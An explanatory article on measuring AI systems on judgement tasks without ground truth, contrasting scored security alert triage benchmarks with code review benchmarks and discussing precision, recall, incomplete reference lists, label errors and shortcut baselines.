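# Evaluating AI systems on judgement tasks without ground truth, such as code review

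## Why code review has no answer key and alert triage does

Organisations now often use AI systems to make assessments, such as whether a security warning deserves attention, a program change is fit to go live, or a scientific paper is sound. The usual way to measure how well a system does this is to compare its answers with ground truth, meaning right answers that someone has established independently of the system. Some assessments have ground truth, but others are judgement tasks, which have no complete set of right answers that competent people would agree on.

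Alert triage in computer security has ground truth, at least when someone has recorded what happened, whereas code review in software development is a judgement task. The two look similar from the outside because both involve examining technical evidence and reaching a verdict, and the AI systems that do this work use the same kind of large language model.

### An alert about web-server errors

A large organisation typically has a security operations centre, a team that watches its computers for signs of attack. The team's software runs detection rules over the activity logs and raises an alert for each match. Alert triage is the first step in handling these alerts, when each one is either dismissed or escalated to an analyst. Most alerts have harmless causes because the rules are written to be broad. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian et al., 2026)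 points out that a dismissed alert may get no second look, which lets a real attack continue, while every needless escalation takes up an analyst's time.

Elastic's published detection rule *Web Server Discovery or Fuzzing Activity*, for example, fires when a single network address makes more than 500 failed requests, for more than 250 different pages, within eleven minutes. An attacker produces this pattern by trying a long list of likely page names to find a forgotten backup file or an unprotected administration page. A company's own link checker also produces it when it crawls a site full of broken links, as does an office whose staff share one internet address when a faulty update moves half the pages. An analyst can usually tell these causes apart. Elastic suggests checking whether the address is on the list of approved internal scanners, whether any requests succeeded, and whether login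 attempts followed from the same source.

The question of whether someone was probing the server has an answer that does not depend on who is asking, however long it takes to find.

Tsegai and colleagues turned such facts into labels using recorded logs from a network under a four-day attack, with annotations marking the events that belonged to the attack. They replayed the logs through ordinary detection software and labelled each resulting alert "attack" if it matched an annotated attack event and "benign" if it didn't. The AI systems under test never saw the labels. The sample includes 33 alerts from a rule described as "Repeated 400s, same source", which closely resembles Elastic's, and all 33 belong to the attack.

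This answer key depends on accurate annotations, since an attack step that the annotators overlooked would count as benign. It also depends on somebody having recorded the attack. In a live operations centre, nobody may ever learn what caused a dismissed alert.

### Counting right and wrong answers

When alerts are labelled, an evaluator can score a system by counting its right and wrong answers. Suppose a system triages 1,000 alerts, 180 of which come from an attack. The counts below are invented, but the proportion of attacks is close to that in Tsegai and colleagues' sample (225 of 1,247).

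| | Attack | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalated | 120 true positives | 30 false positives | 150 |
| Dismissed | 60 false negatives | 790 true negatives | 850 |
| Total | 180 | 820 | 1,000 |

A positive is a case that the system reports as a problem, and a negative is one that it passes over. "True" and "false" record whether the label agrees. Four standard measures follow from the table:

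- The base rate is the share of cases in which the problem is present: 180/1,000, or 18%.
- Precision is the share of the system's reported problems that are real: 120/150, or 0.80.
- Recall is the share of real problems that the system reports: 120/180, or 0.67.
- F1 combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR/(P + R), here 0.73. It stays low if either of them is low.

Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is 91% here. That is less impressive than it sounds, because a system that dismissed every alert would score 82% while catching no real threats.

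Precision also depends heavily on the base rate. Suppose the same system, with the same recall and false alarm rate (30 in 820 harmless alerts), processes 1,000 alerts of which only 18 are attacks. It catches 12 of the attacks and escalates about 36 harmless alerts. Precision falls from 0.80 to 0.25, although the system is no worse at its job. Real operations centres see far fewer attacks per alert than the original sample contains, so a precision figure means little without the base rate.

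An evaluator can measure precision by checking only what the system reported, but has to know about every real problem, including the ones nobody reported, to measure recall. This is easy with 1,000 labelled alerts.

### A pull request with three problems

A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for review before anyone merges them into the main program. At Google, where nearly every change goes through review, the author sends the change to one or more colleagues. They comment and the author revises until a reviewer marks the change "looks good to me". Google requires three approvals. Another engineer confirms that the code is correct and understandable, an owner of that part of the codebase agrees that the change belongs there, and someone trained in the programming language's conventions approves the style. Often one person gives all three.

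Imagine a pull request for an online shop. It adds a function that sends a payment request again if no reply arrives within five seconds. A careful reader could object to three things in it:

- A slow reply does not mean that the payment failed, so the second request may charge the customer twice. This is a bug.
- Each attempt runs in its own thread (a separate strand of execution inside the program), which makes the code harder to follow and perhaps no faster. This is a questionable design choice.
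- The function's name is "handle", which gives the next developer no hint of payments or repetition.

These are ordinary review comments. Google's *How to write code review comments* gives an objection much like the one about threads as its example of a well-phrased comment, and it suggests the label "Nit" for minor points like the one about the name.

Suppose an AI reviewer posts three comments. It reports the double charge and the unclear name but misses the problem with the threads. Its third comment is a new suggestion, to make the five-second wait a setting that the shop can change. To score this review, an evaluator needs reference findings, which are the issues that a benchmark lists as real, and the score depends on how long that list is.

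| Reference findings | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double charge only | 1/3 | 1/1 | 0.50 |
| Double charge, threads, name | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0.67 |
| All of these and the waiting time | 3/3 | 3/4 | 0.86 |

The review is identical in every row. There is also no cell for true negatives, because nobody can count the things that are not wrong with a piece of code. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) formally describes a reviewer as receiving the pull request and the existing code and returning a set of *m* comments, where *m* is not fixed in advance.

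### Why nobody can finish the list

Part of the trouble is that lists of known issues are incomplete. In *CodeReviewBench*, Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) report on 50 pull requests that curators reviewed several times. Each pass found real issues that the previous one had missed, with no sign that later passes would stop finding more. They have some interest in saying so, since their own benchmark relies mainly on a different signal, but others have reached the same conclusion. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026) takes its reference findings from known fixes and does not report precision, on the grounds that a comment outside the list may still be valid and a fix may reflect only one of several good designs.

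Using human reviewers' comments as the answer key does not help much, because reviewers leave things out. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) reports that most code review benchmarks treat these comments as ground truth, so they have the same gaps. Such gaps can be large in the review of scientific papers, another judgement task. *CoCoReviewBench* (2026) sorted the reviews of 3,900 machine-learning papers into 23 subcategories of things a reviewer might assess, and found that the average reviewer covered about five.

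Some problems in a pull request come to light only after the code has been running for months. Pereira and colleagues start from bugs that surfaced later in open-source projects and trace the faulty lines back to the pull request that introduced them. The double charge could get a label this way once enough customers had complained. However, the method covers only failures that someone ran into, reported and managed to trace, and it labels one defect per pull request, leaving any others unlabelled.

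It takes even longer to learn whether using threads was a good choice. A code owner at Google is supposed to ask whether a change will be easy or difficult to maintain, and that may not be clear for years. Even then the answer will be incomplete, because nobody will have maintained the version without threads for comparison.

Finally, competent reviewers apply different standards. *Code Reviews with Divergent Review Scores* (2021) describes a patch to Qt, a toolkit for building applications. One reviewer approved the patch with a score of +2, while another blocked it with −2 because they wanted it to cover more before it was merged. The two argued about the scope for five days without agreeing, and a month later the author abandoned the patch. Nothing in that account suggests that either reviewer had misread the code.

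*Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026), on experts who assess business proposals, argues that experts can hold different but reasonable standards and that a single stable standard may not exist. A split between reviewers may therefore reflect these different standards rather than errors around one correct verdict. Zhang and colleagues observe that in code review, the usefulness of a comment also depends partly on whether the code's author already knew of the issue and on the project's current priorities.

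Google limits arguments in code review by telling reviewers to accept the author's approach unless an alternative would make the code easier to understand or better at its job. This is sensible management, but it settles who makes the final decision without establishing who was right.

### What more information could settle

In principle, more information would fix incompleteness and delay. With unlimited curators and knowledge of the next ten years, an evaluator could list every bug in the shop's pull request and every hour the review threads took. But two people with different standards could still disagree about whether those hours were well spent.

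Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, puts this distinction into mathematics. Let X be the input that a model receives and Y the target output. The entropy H(Y) measures, in bits, how uncertain Y is before anyone has seen the input, and the mutual information I(X;Y) measures how much of that uncertainty the input removes. The reliability ceiling of the task is then

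R = I(X;Y) / H(Y)

and no model that sees only X can exceed it, whatever its size. What is missing from perfect reliability splits into two parts:

1 − R = resolvable gap + subjective gap

More context, such as the rest of the codebase, would close the resolvable gap, but nothing would close the subjective one because it concerns questions with no fixed answer.

As an invented example, let Y be a randomly chosen competent reviewer's verdict on whether a comment deserves action, and suppose these verdicts split evenly overall, so that H(Y) is one bit. Suppose also that anyone who sees only the code change can predict the verdict on a given comment with 70% confidence, which leaves 0.88 bits of uncertainty. Finally, suppose that full knowledge of the project would raise that confidence only to 90%, because one reviewer in ten would still disagree, which leaves 0.47 bits. The ceiling R is then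 1 − 0.88 = 0.12, the resolvable gap is 0.88 − 0.47 = 0.41, and the subjective gap is the remaining 0.47.

The formula does not show how to tell the two gaps apart in a real case, and an apparent clash of standards sometimes arises only because a comment left something out. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) compares two separately written sets of hidden tests, each used to determine whether a code change had dealt with a reviewer's comment. They gave the same result in 92.8% of assessments. The disagreements were concentrated where the comment's intent was unclear. One such question was whether a function that retries failed requests must give up immediately on errors that are bound to recur. The reviewer could settle that in a moment, whereas the dispute over the Qt patch lasted five days with both parties taking part.

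### From crashes to matters of taste

Checkability is therefore a matter of degree. *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* (Giannone, Eyceoz and colleagues, 2026) sorts whole fields by how easily their answers can be checked. Software can easily check a mathematical answer symbolically and a program by running it. An engineering design needs a solver, which can be slow and fragile, and a medical answer needs someone or something to assess its meaning.

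A single code review can span most of that range. If a reviewer claims that the program crashes on an empty order, anyone can check by submitting one. A warning from static analysis software, which examines code without running it, takes more work to check, but a developer can usually settle it by tracing whether the suspect path can ever occur. The objection to the threads is partly checkable. A speed test would show whether they make the program faster, but it may never be settled whether the gain justifies the added complexity. If a name like "handle" breaks a written naming rule, a tool can flag it, but somebody still had to choose the rule.

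Benchmark authors understandably focus on the parts of review they can check. Pereira and colleagues include only defects of function, performance, reliability and security, because these can be verified, and leave style to automatic tools or human judgement. But the parts of review that are easy to label may be the less important ones. Google reports that catching errors is not the main benefit it gets from review, and that it cares more about whether other engineers will be able to understand the code as the codebase grows. An AI reviewer could find every planted bug and still be poor at judging whether other engineers will understand the code.

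Evaluating an AI reviewer therefore raises two questions. How can we measure its performance on tasks where nobody can supply labels? And how much can we infer about that performance from its results on labelled tasks, such as alert triage?

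## How alert triage is scored when outcomes are known

Even with labels, evaluators can reach very different conclusions about how well AI systems triage alerts. Tsegai and colleagues found that the best of five common approaches missed 40% of attack alerts. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) reports a model that judged 98 out of 100 alerts correctly. Both figures can be right because the tests involve different tasks and use different measures.

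### Turning a recorded attack into a test

Tsegai and colleagues call their test ALERT-BENCH. They started from an existing collection of logs covering eight attack scenarios and picked the one with the fewest alerts, which made it practical to run several systems on the same sample. They then built the test in four steps:

1. They replayed the logs through Wazuh, a program that gathers logs from many machines and raises alerts. They kept the original times and machine names, so the activity around each alert stayed searchable.
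2. They matched the alerts to the annotated attack events, using a procedure published with an earlier alert dataset.
3. They drew the sample of 1,247 alerts, keeping roughly the original proportion of attacks.
4. They gave each AI system one alert at a time, with no supporting evidence but with tools for searching the logs. The system could look up related alerts, follow an address or user name through the records, count alerts and look for unusual patterns. It chose what to search for and when to stop, and then escalated or dismissed the alert.

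This is closer to an analyst's job than a multiple-choice test is, because a system can fail by looking in the wrong place as well as by misreading what it finds.

Almost all of the 225 attack alerts come from two activities. Attempts to guess the names of directories on a web server account for 126, a scan for weaknesses in WordPress, a program for running websites, accounts for 94, and the other five come from other activity.

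### Five approaches with the same model

All five approaches used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, so the results say little about the best current models. They differ in how they organise the investigation:

- Direct-Prompt makes up to three searches and then gives a verdict.
- ReAct makes up to five searches, choosing each one in light of the previous result.
- Self-Consistency runs three separate ReAct investigations and takes the majority verdict.
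- Self-Refine investigates, then critiques and revises its own verdict.
- Chain-of-Verification writes and answers a set of checking questions before it revises its verdict.

Direct-Prompt, the simplest of them, did best, with a recall of 0.596 and an F1 of 0.744. The other four had F1 scores between 0.371 and 0.625. Direct-Prompt's two scores are enough to work out its full results:

| | Attack | Benign | Total |
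|---|---|---|---|
| Escalated | 134 | 1 | 135 |
| Dismissed | 91 | 1,021 | 1,112 |
| Total | 225 | 1,022 | 1,247 |

Tsegai and colleagues add three measures that matter to a security team. In the formulas, TP and FP are true and false positives, and TN and FN are true and false negatives.

- The false-negative rate, FN/(TP + FN), is the share of attack alerts that the system dismisses. It equals one minus recall. For Direct-Prompt it is 91/225, or 40.4%.
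- Investigation load, (TP + FP)/total, is the share of all alerts that the system sends to an analyst. Here it is 135/1,247, or 10.8%.
- Negative predictive value, TN/(TN + FN), is the share of dismissed alerts that really are benign. Here it is 1,021/1,112, or 91.8%.

The last figure is less reassuring than it looks, because a system that dismissed everything would score 82% on this measure too.

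A low investigation load can also be misleading. Self-Consistency had the lowest, at 8.5%, but it missed 54.2% of the attacks. Since 18% of the alerts are attacks, any system with a load below 18% must be missing some of them.

Extra computation did not help. Chain-of-Verification used 33,438 tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes) per alert, compared with 5,075 for Direct-Prompt, and had the lowest F1 of the five methods. The gap between Direct-Prompt and each of the others is too large to attribute to chance, but the order of the other four is less certain.

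A standard 95% confidence interval for Direct-Prompt's recall runs from 0.53 to 0.66. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because many alerts come from the same scans and each approach investigated each alert only once.

### Why another benchmark reports 98%

The higher figure comes from SIABench, a benchmark by Jajodia and colleagues. They split recorded network traffic into files of about 10,000 packets (the small units of data sent over a network) and ran detection software on them to produce alerts. They gave the AI system an alert with the matching file and asked whether the alert was real or false. The labels came from the original datasets, which record the connections that belonged to attacks.

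On the first set of 100 alerts, half of them real, OpenAI's GPT-5 identified 48 of the 50 attacks and all 50 false alarms. The figures from the two benchmarks look more alike on some measures than on others:

| | GPT-4.1 with Direct-Prompt, ALERT-BENCH | GPT-5, SIABench |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 92.6% | 98% |
| Accuracy of dismissing everything | 82% | 50% |
| Precision | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Recall | 0.60 | 0.96 |
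| F1 | 0.74 | 0.98 |

SIABench's 98% is accuracy and ALERT-BENCH's 0.744 is F1, so the two scores are not directly comparable. The gap between the benchmarks is widest on recall, but even there its cause is unknown because the tests differ in several ways. GPT-5 is a newer model than GPT-4.1, the attacks are different, and one benchmark supplies the evidence while the other requires the system to find it.

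Differences in access to evidence probably explain some of the gap, since the system was much more likely to miss attacks in ALERT-BENCH when its searches found nothing. Measuring how much would require running the same model on the same alerts with and without the evidence supplied, which neither paper does.

SIABench also has a second set of 35 alerts, which shows how misleading accuracy can be. Thirty of the alerts are false alarms, so dismissing all 35 would be 85.7% accurate. DeepSeek-Reasoner, a model with openly available weights, got the same score, and GPT-5 scored 97.1%. The set contains only five attacks, and each of the four models tested caught four of them.

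### Counting missed attacks more heavily

F1 weights precision and recall equally, which rarely suits a security team, because a missed attack may do far more harm than a false alarm. *SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this difference in its score.

Their benchmark has 794 cases based on 129 incident patterns from internal security records at Amazon Web Services, the cloud computing company where they work. They re-enacted attacks in cloud accounts set up for the purpose, and staged harmless activity that looked suspicious, such as routine administration. A language model helped produce variations, which engineers reviewed. The labels are unusually reliable because the evaluators knew what had happened in each account.

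Let D be the detection rate, meaning the share of attacks that the system escalates, and J the rejection rate, meaning the share of harmless alerts that it dismisses. The weighted score is

F = (1 + β²) × D × J / (β² × J + D)

with β = 3, which gives detection much more weight than rejection. The company's own agent detected 97.1% of attacks and rejected 73.4% of harmless alerts, for a reported score of 0.942. (The paper prints D and J the other way round in the denominator. That version would give 0.75, whereas the formula above gives 0.94, so the mistake seems to be in the printing.)

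For comparison, Begimher and colleagues estimate that experienced human analysts detect 85–90% of attacks and reject 70–80% of harmless alerts, which gives a score of about 0.86. These figures come from operational data, not from analysts working through the 794 cases. The analysts' alerts may have been harder or easier, so the comparison does not establish that the agent is better than a human analyst.

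The weighting also makes 0.86 easier to beat than it looks. A system that caught every attack but rejected only 40% of harmless alerts would score 0.87. That trade might be acceptable when attacks are common, as they are in SIR-Bench, where they make up 60% of the cases. In a stream of 1,000 alerts with only 18 attacks, the company's agent would catch 17 or 18 of them and raise about 260 false alarms. Its precision would be around 6%, but its weighted score would not change.

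### Alerts about code

Static analysis tools give software developers long lists of warnings about possible bugs, and someone has to decide which are real. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) examines 433 such warnings from the Chinese technology company Tencent, and 328 of them were false alarms. Inspecting a warning by hand took 10 to 20 minutes, so one person would need 72 to 144 hours to label the whole set.

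Klieber, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLMs to Adjudicate Static-Analysis Alerts with Error Reduction Techniques*, tested how well language models could take over the job of judging static-analysis warnings. They used three collections of test programs (Juliet, FormAI and SV-COMP) and two methods for reducing mistakes. Both methods run the model several times on the same warning. The first, a consistency check, compares the verdicts. The second asks the model to weigh the reasoning from each run and choose a verdict.

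With these methods, the tested models reached at least 98% recall on every collection. Recall here counts a bug as caught if the tool flags it for repair or for human review. Specificity, the share of false alarms that the tool correctly dismisses, was at least 94.8%. The consistency check can detect a model whose verdicts vary, but not one that makes the same mistake every time.

Klieber and colleagues also had a language model write programs to trigger the suspected flaws. Suppose the warning is that a function can write past the end of a 16-character storage area. A trigger program would call the function with 17 characters, and anyone could run it to see the overflow. A validity check threw out every trigger program aimed at a false alarm, so a program that passed was strong evidence of a real bug. But if the model fails to write a working trigger, the code may be safe, or the model may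 not have found the right input.

Results on real code are less encouraging. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026) examines warnings about Android kernel drivers, the low-level code that controls a device's hardware. Every language model tested dismissed confirmed bugs when it made the final decision. Klieber and colleagues used different models and methods, but the finding is a reason not to expect 98% recall outside a test collection.

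### How far to trust the labels

All of these scores assume the labels are right. ALERT-BENCH treats any alert that matched no annotated attack event as benign. If the annotations omit an attack step, escalating it would therefore be scored as a false alarm and dismissing it as correct.

Direct-Prompt escalated only one alert labelled benign, so only the second mistake could matter much. If ten of the 1,021 benign-labelled alerts it dismissed were really attack steps, its recall would fall from 0.60 to 0.57. Recall would drop below one half only if there were more than 40 such steps, so a few gaps in the annotations would not change the overall result.

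Tsegai and colleagues also looked for attack alerts whose log line was identical to a benign one apart from the time and a process number, and found three. No system could tell these from benign alerts by reading the alert alone, although the surrounding activity might still show which they were.

Labels assigned by hand can also be wrong. In a few cases where the model disagreed with Klieber and colleagues' verdict, its explanation convinced them that they had been wrong. Correcting those labels was reasonable, but if evaluators recheck only the labels that the model disputes, the corrections can only raise its score, and cases where the model agrees with a wrong label stay hidden. *VulnSAGE* (2026), which also deals with static analysis warnings, avoids relying on the model's explanations by checking 48 reports against the source code and, where one existed, the developers' later fix.

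### A two-line rule that beats every system

Accurate labels can still make a poor test if something superficial gives them away. In ALERT-BENCH, the detection rule that raised an alert very nearly does:

| Detection rule | Attack | Benign |
|---|---|---|
| Web server 400 error | 187 | 0 |
| Repeated 400s, same source | 33 | 0 |
| Successful email login | 0 | 433 |
| Generic intrusion-detection event | 0 | 275 |
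| Start of an encrypted connection | 3 | 273 |
| Antivirus database update | 0 | 25 |
| 14 other rules | 2 | 16 |

A 400 error is a web server's way of reporting that something is wrong with a request. Consider a program that escalates every alert from the first two rules and dismisses everything else. It would catch 220 of the 225 attacks without a single false alarm:

- Precision = 220/220 = 1
- Recall = 220/225 = 0.978
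- F1 = (2 × 1 × 0.978)/(1 + 0.978) = 0.989

This is higher than the score of any system in the paper, including the paper's own more elaborate design, AIDA, which scored 0.958. The program never searches the logs and requires no AI.

The comparison isn't entirely fair, since whoever wrote the program would have seen the labels first and the AI systems had not. The program might also fail on another network, where it would escalate every error that a link checker caused.

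Tsegai and colleagues mention that the attacks are concentrated in these two rules, but they do not report how a rule lookup or any other simple baseline would perform. They left out classifiers trained on labelled data because their study was about systems that need no such training. They also tested AIDA on a second scenario with different attacks, which is a useful safeguard against success that depends on one network's quirks.

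The shortcut does not explain GPT-4.1's poor results, because the model clearly wasn't using it: at least 86 of Direct-Prompt's 91 missed attacks came from the two web-server rules. But the shortcut does make high scores hard to interpret, since a system that treated every web error as suspicious would get nearly full marks. The sample contains no harmless web errors, so it doesn't test what makes these alerts difficult for an analyst, which is telling whether the errors came from an attacker or from something like a link checker.

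### Right verdicts without an investigation

Other benchmarks also allow shortcuts. One of the two datasets behind SIABench stores attack traffic and harmless traffic in separate recordings. A system could therefore do well on the 100 alerts from that dataset by checking whether the file contained anything that looked like an attack, without working out what triggered the alert. Nobody has shown that GPT-5 did this, but its 98% score does not rule it out.

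A model may also recall the answer to a test case instead of analysing the code. Klieber and colleagues removed identifying details from the Juliet programs and found that o4-mini, one of the models they tested, could often still identify the test case. A further experiment suggested, but didn't establish, that the model was reasoning about the code and not just reciting an answer. They therefore base their broader claims mainly on FormAI, for which they had written their own labels and kept them unpublished. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes a related problem with older methods, in which classifiers trained to sort static analysis warnings benefited from data leakage, meaning that their training data contained information about the answers.

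A correct label does not show that a system exercised judgement, because the system would get the same score whether it weighed the evidence, recognised the test case or followed a crude rule that happened to work.

Begimher and colleagues try to get around this by scoring the investigation as well as the verdict. Their engineers listed the facts that a thorough investigation of each case should uncover, and marked those that are not in the alert. An agent that only restates the alert gets no credit for the marked facts. They report that their agent found an average of 5.67 new facts per attack, or 41.9% of those on the list.

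The idea is sound, but the published figures contain errors. The paper reports that 68.4% of attacks had at least five new facts and 64.6% had at least three, which is impossible because every attack in the first group also belongs in the second. The method also makes scoring more subjective, since what a thorough investigation should uncover is partly a matter of opinion, while whether an alert came from an attack has one answer. The engineers' lists of new facts overlapped by about 81% on average, even though their own team had staged the attacks.

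A simpler safeguard is to collect alerts from a single rule, some set off by attackers and others by link checkers or faulty updates, so that the rule's name doesn't reveal which alerts are real attacks. A system could still find some other shortcut.

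## Scoring a review against a list of known issues

Most code review benchmarks use a partial list of known issues because nobody can label every issue in a pull request. An evaluator compiles the list for each pull request, runs the AI reviewer, identifies which of its comments describe a listed issue, and computes precision and recall as if the list were complete. Benchmarks differ mainly in where the list comes from and how the evaluator matches comments to it.

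### Comparing the words

Early benchmarks used human reviewers' comments as the list of known issues, often with only one comment per code change, and matched the AI's comments to them by text similarity. A common measure is BLEU, which ranges from 0 to 1 and depends on how many short sequences of words two texts share.

Suppose a human reviewer of the online shop's pull request wrote "Retrying here could charge the customer twice" and an AI reviewer wrote "If the first payment was only slow, a second request duplicates it." Both found the same bug, but their comments share only the word "the". The comment "Retrying here could never charge the customer twice" would score much higher on word overlap because it contains every word of the human's comment, although it says the opposite.

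Text similarity also penalises a reviewer for noticing a different problem from the one the human reviewer raised. *CRScore* (Naik, Alenius and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a code change that converts a value to text and checks whether the result is sixteen zeros. The human reviewer asked whether the conversion might slow the program down. A model commented that the condition was odd and unlikely ever to be true. Both comments are valid, but the model's BLEU score was 0.0458.

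Naik and colleagues tested how much this matters in practice. Two of them rated the reviews that nine systems wrote for a sample of 300 code changes. The team then checked whether each automatic measure ranked the systems in the same order as the human ratings, using a correlation where 1 means the same order, 0 means no relationship and −1 means the reverse order.

| Measure | What it compares | Correlation with human ranking |
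|---|---|---|
| BLEU | Shared runs of words | −0.30 |
| ROUGE-L | Longest shared sequence of words | 0.02 |
| BERTScore | Similarity of meaning, word by word | 0.35 |
| chrF++ | Shared runs of characters and words | 0.60 |
| CRScore | Similarity of meaning to a machine-written list | 0.95 |
| LLM judge (a GPT model) | Whatever the model considers relevant | 0.98 |

With only nine systems, none of the first four figures is reliably different from zero, so picking a code reviewer by its BLEU score may be no better than picking one at random.

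CRScore scores a review without comparing it to a human comment. A language model and some static analysis tools list claims and possible issues for the code change, and CRScore then measures how close in meaning each sentence of the review is to each item. A sentence matches an item if their similarity passes a threshold. The share of sentences that match at least one item serves as precision, the share of items matched by at least one sentence serves as recall, and the final score combines the two as F1 does.

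The human raters judged about 83% of the machine-written items to be correct. However, they used a corrected version of the same list when they rated the reviews. That favours a measure built on the list, so the 0.95 is probably somewhat too high.

### Comparing the meaning

Newer benchmarks mostly leave the matching to an LLM judge, a language model that reads the two comments and decides whether they raise the same issue. For this to work, the judge needs a definition of "the same issue". *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* counts two comments as a match if the code change needed to address one would also resolve, or largely resolve, the other. The two comments about the double charge match because one fix would resolve both.

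The paper also lets one comment match several reference findings, and several comments match the same finding, but it counts each reference finding only once, so a reviewer can't raise its recall by repeating itself. The judge makes mistakes that directly affect the scores, but it doesn't lower a reviewer's score because of how a comment is worded.

### Cleaning and extending the list

A good judge is of little use if the list of issues is bad, and lists taken straight from human comments often are. *LAURA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier estimate that about a quarter of the entries in two widely used datasets are low quality, and about 32% in one of them, CodeReviewer. *Benchmarking LLMs for Fine-Grained Code Review with Enriched Context in Practice* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a low-quality entry, a comment that reads only "Remove it" and refers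 to code the author later changed or deleted. An AI reviewer could not reasonably be expected to reproduce that comment.

Hu and colleagues filter out comments by bots, comments on outdated code and comments that a language model classifies as too generic. LangChain, a company that makes tools for building AI agents, also found raw review comments too noisy to use as labels, since many were quibbles or questions. It had a language model flag the weak ones, then checked the rest by hand.

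Filtering removes bad items but can't add missing ones. It also doesn't help when every pull request in a benchmark is flawed, because such a benchmark never tests whether a reviewer can report nothing when there is nothing to report. SWR-Bench, a 2025 benchmark with 1,000 pull requests from open-source Python projects, balances pull requests that needed changes with clean ones, so an AI reviewer that finds fault with everything will do badly on the clean half.

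Including examples labelled "clean" is sensible, but the label can only mean that nobody found anything worth changing. Pereira and colleagues raise a related objection about the other examples, where SWR-Bench scores comments against changes that people have verified, even though whether a change was needed is partly a matter of opinion.

In *AACR-Bench*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) add issues that human reviewers did not raise. They began with 200 pull requests in ten programming languages and extracted 391 issues from the human reviewers' discussions. Six language models then reviewed the same pull requests using two review systems. Eighty software engineers checked the resulting 2,145 comments, with at least two engineers on each comment and a core team of six to settle disagreements. This added 1,114 issues, for a total of 1,505. If the list had come only from the human comments,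 a review that raised any of the added issues, about three quarters of the total, would have been marked as raising a false alarm.

The longer list still produces low scores, and they depend heavily on how much the reviewer writes. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, had these results in two of the set-ups tested:

| | As an agent that explores the code | One fragment of the change at a time |
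|---|---|---|
| Comments per pull request (approximate) | 2 | 37 |
| Precision | 39.9% | 8.7% |
| Recall | 10.1% | 42.9% |
| F1 | 16.1% | 14.5% |

(The first row is an estimate from the precision and recall, assuming one comment for each issue found.) The two F1 scores are nearly the same, but most developers would have a preference between two comments that are often right and 37 that are mostly wrong.

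Extending a list with the help of language models also biases scores in favour of those models. All five models that Zhang, Yu and colleagues tested had helped to write the list, so an issue that one of them noticed had a good chance of being on it. The list could not include issues that only another model could find. A new model would therefore be at a disadvantage, and would score worse the more its findings differed from those of the five.

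### One known bug per pull request

Engineers who check a comment are still giving an opinion, whereas Pereira and colleagues rely on bugs that surfaced later. These come from SWE-bench, a collection of reported problems in open-source Python projects, each paired with the code that resolved it. Other researchers use SWE-bench to test whether AI systems can repair bugs. CR-Bench-v2 turns it into a test of whether they can spot them beforehand:

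1. A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, discards cases that a more careful review could not have prevented, such as requests for new features.
2. Version-control records show which earlier pull request last changed the lines that the fix replaced.
3. The procedure keeps only the cases that lead back to exactly one pull request.
4. The language model writes a short description of the bug, which becomes the reference finding, and labels its type and severity.

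Filtering leaves 584 of the 2,294 cases in SWE-bench. The published results use a smaller set of 174, from the part of SWE-bench that people had checked.

One of the bugs was in Django, a toolkit for building websites. It affected a function that turns web addresses into links, leaving out any punctuation at the end of the address. The function calculated where to cut the address after converting codes such as "&lt;" to single characters, but applied that position to the original text, where each code was several characters long. As a result, stray letters appeared after the link. An AI reviewer gets credit if one of its comments on the original pull request points this out.

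A bug like this is clearly real, but it may be matched to the wrong pull request. The last change to a line may only have reformatted it, and the reviewer is then expected to find a bug that was already there.

Pereira and colleagues use an LLM judge to sort each comment into one of three groups. A "bug hit" identifies the known bug, a "valid suggestion" makes some other reasonable point, and "noise" is wrong, irrelevant or impossible to act on. Two measures follow. The known-defect detection rate is the share of pull requests in which the reviewer found the known bug:

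KDDR = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_B) / B

where B is the number of pull requests, and dᵢ is 1 if at least one comment on pull request i is a bug hit and 0 otherwise. The usefulness rate is the share of comments that are not noise:

U = (H + S) / R

where H is the number of bug hits, S the number of valid suggestions and R the total number of comments.

The table shows the commercial product Gemini Code Assist and, for each other system, the stronger version, in which the model revises its review before submitting it. The figures are averages over three judges.

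| System | Known-defect detection rate | Usefulness rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 33.7% | 72.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.0% | 89.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 21.6% | 68.6% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 13.4% | 61.2% |
| Gemini Code Assist | 8.1% | 78.0% |

Even the best systems missed about two thirds of the bugs. They did better on serious ones. GPT-5.2 found 45.8% of the high-severity bugs and 27.0% of the medium-severity ones. Gemini Code Assist found about 14 of the 174 bugs, although most of its comments made a reasonable point and it ranks second in this table on usefulness.

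Current systems could score higher than these figures. The models tested are no longer the newest, and the reviewers could neither run the code nor look at the rest of the project, except possibly Gemini Code Assist, whose workings are undisclosed. On the other hand, the bugs and their fixes are public, so the models may have seen some of them in training.

The usefulness rate is the less reliable of the two measures because it isn't checked against any ground truth. The judge decides whether a comment makes a valid point, and is told to choose "noise" only when a comment really seems annoying or unhelpful. The three judges' usefulness rates for Gemini Code Assist's comments ranged from 58% to 98%, while their figures for its detection rate were all within about one percentage point of each other.

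But using the list alone would be worse. GPT-5.2 wrote about 1,600 comments on the 174 pull requests, roughly nine on each, and found about 57 of the known bugs. If one comment accounts for each bug found, only around 4% of the comments match the list. The comments therefore have a precision of 4% or a usefulness of 90%, depending on how we treat the ones that aren't about a known bug.

### What an unfinished list does to the scores

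Suppose a pull request has a list of five reference findings, and a reviewer posts ten comments. Three match the list, four are valid but unlisted, and three are wrong. An evaluator who relies on the list will count the seven unmatched comments as false alarms and report a precision of 30%, when the true precision is 70%.

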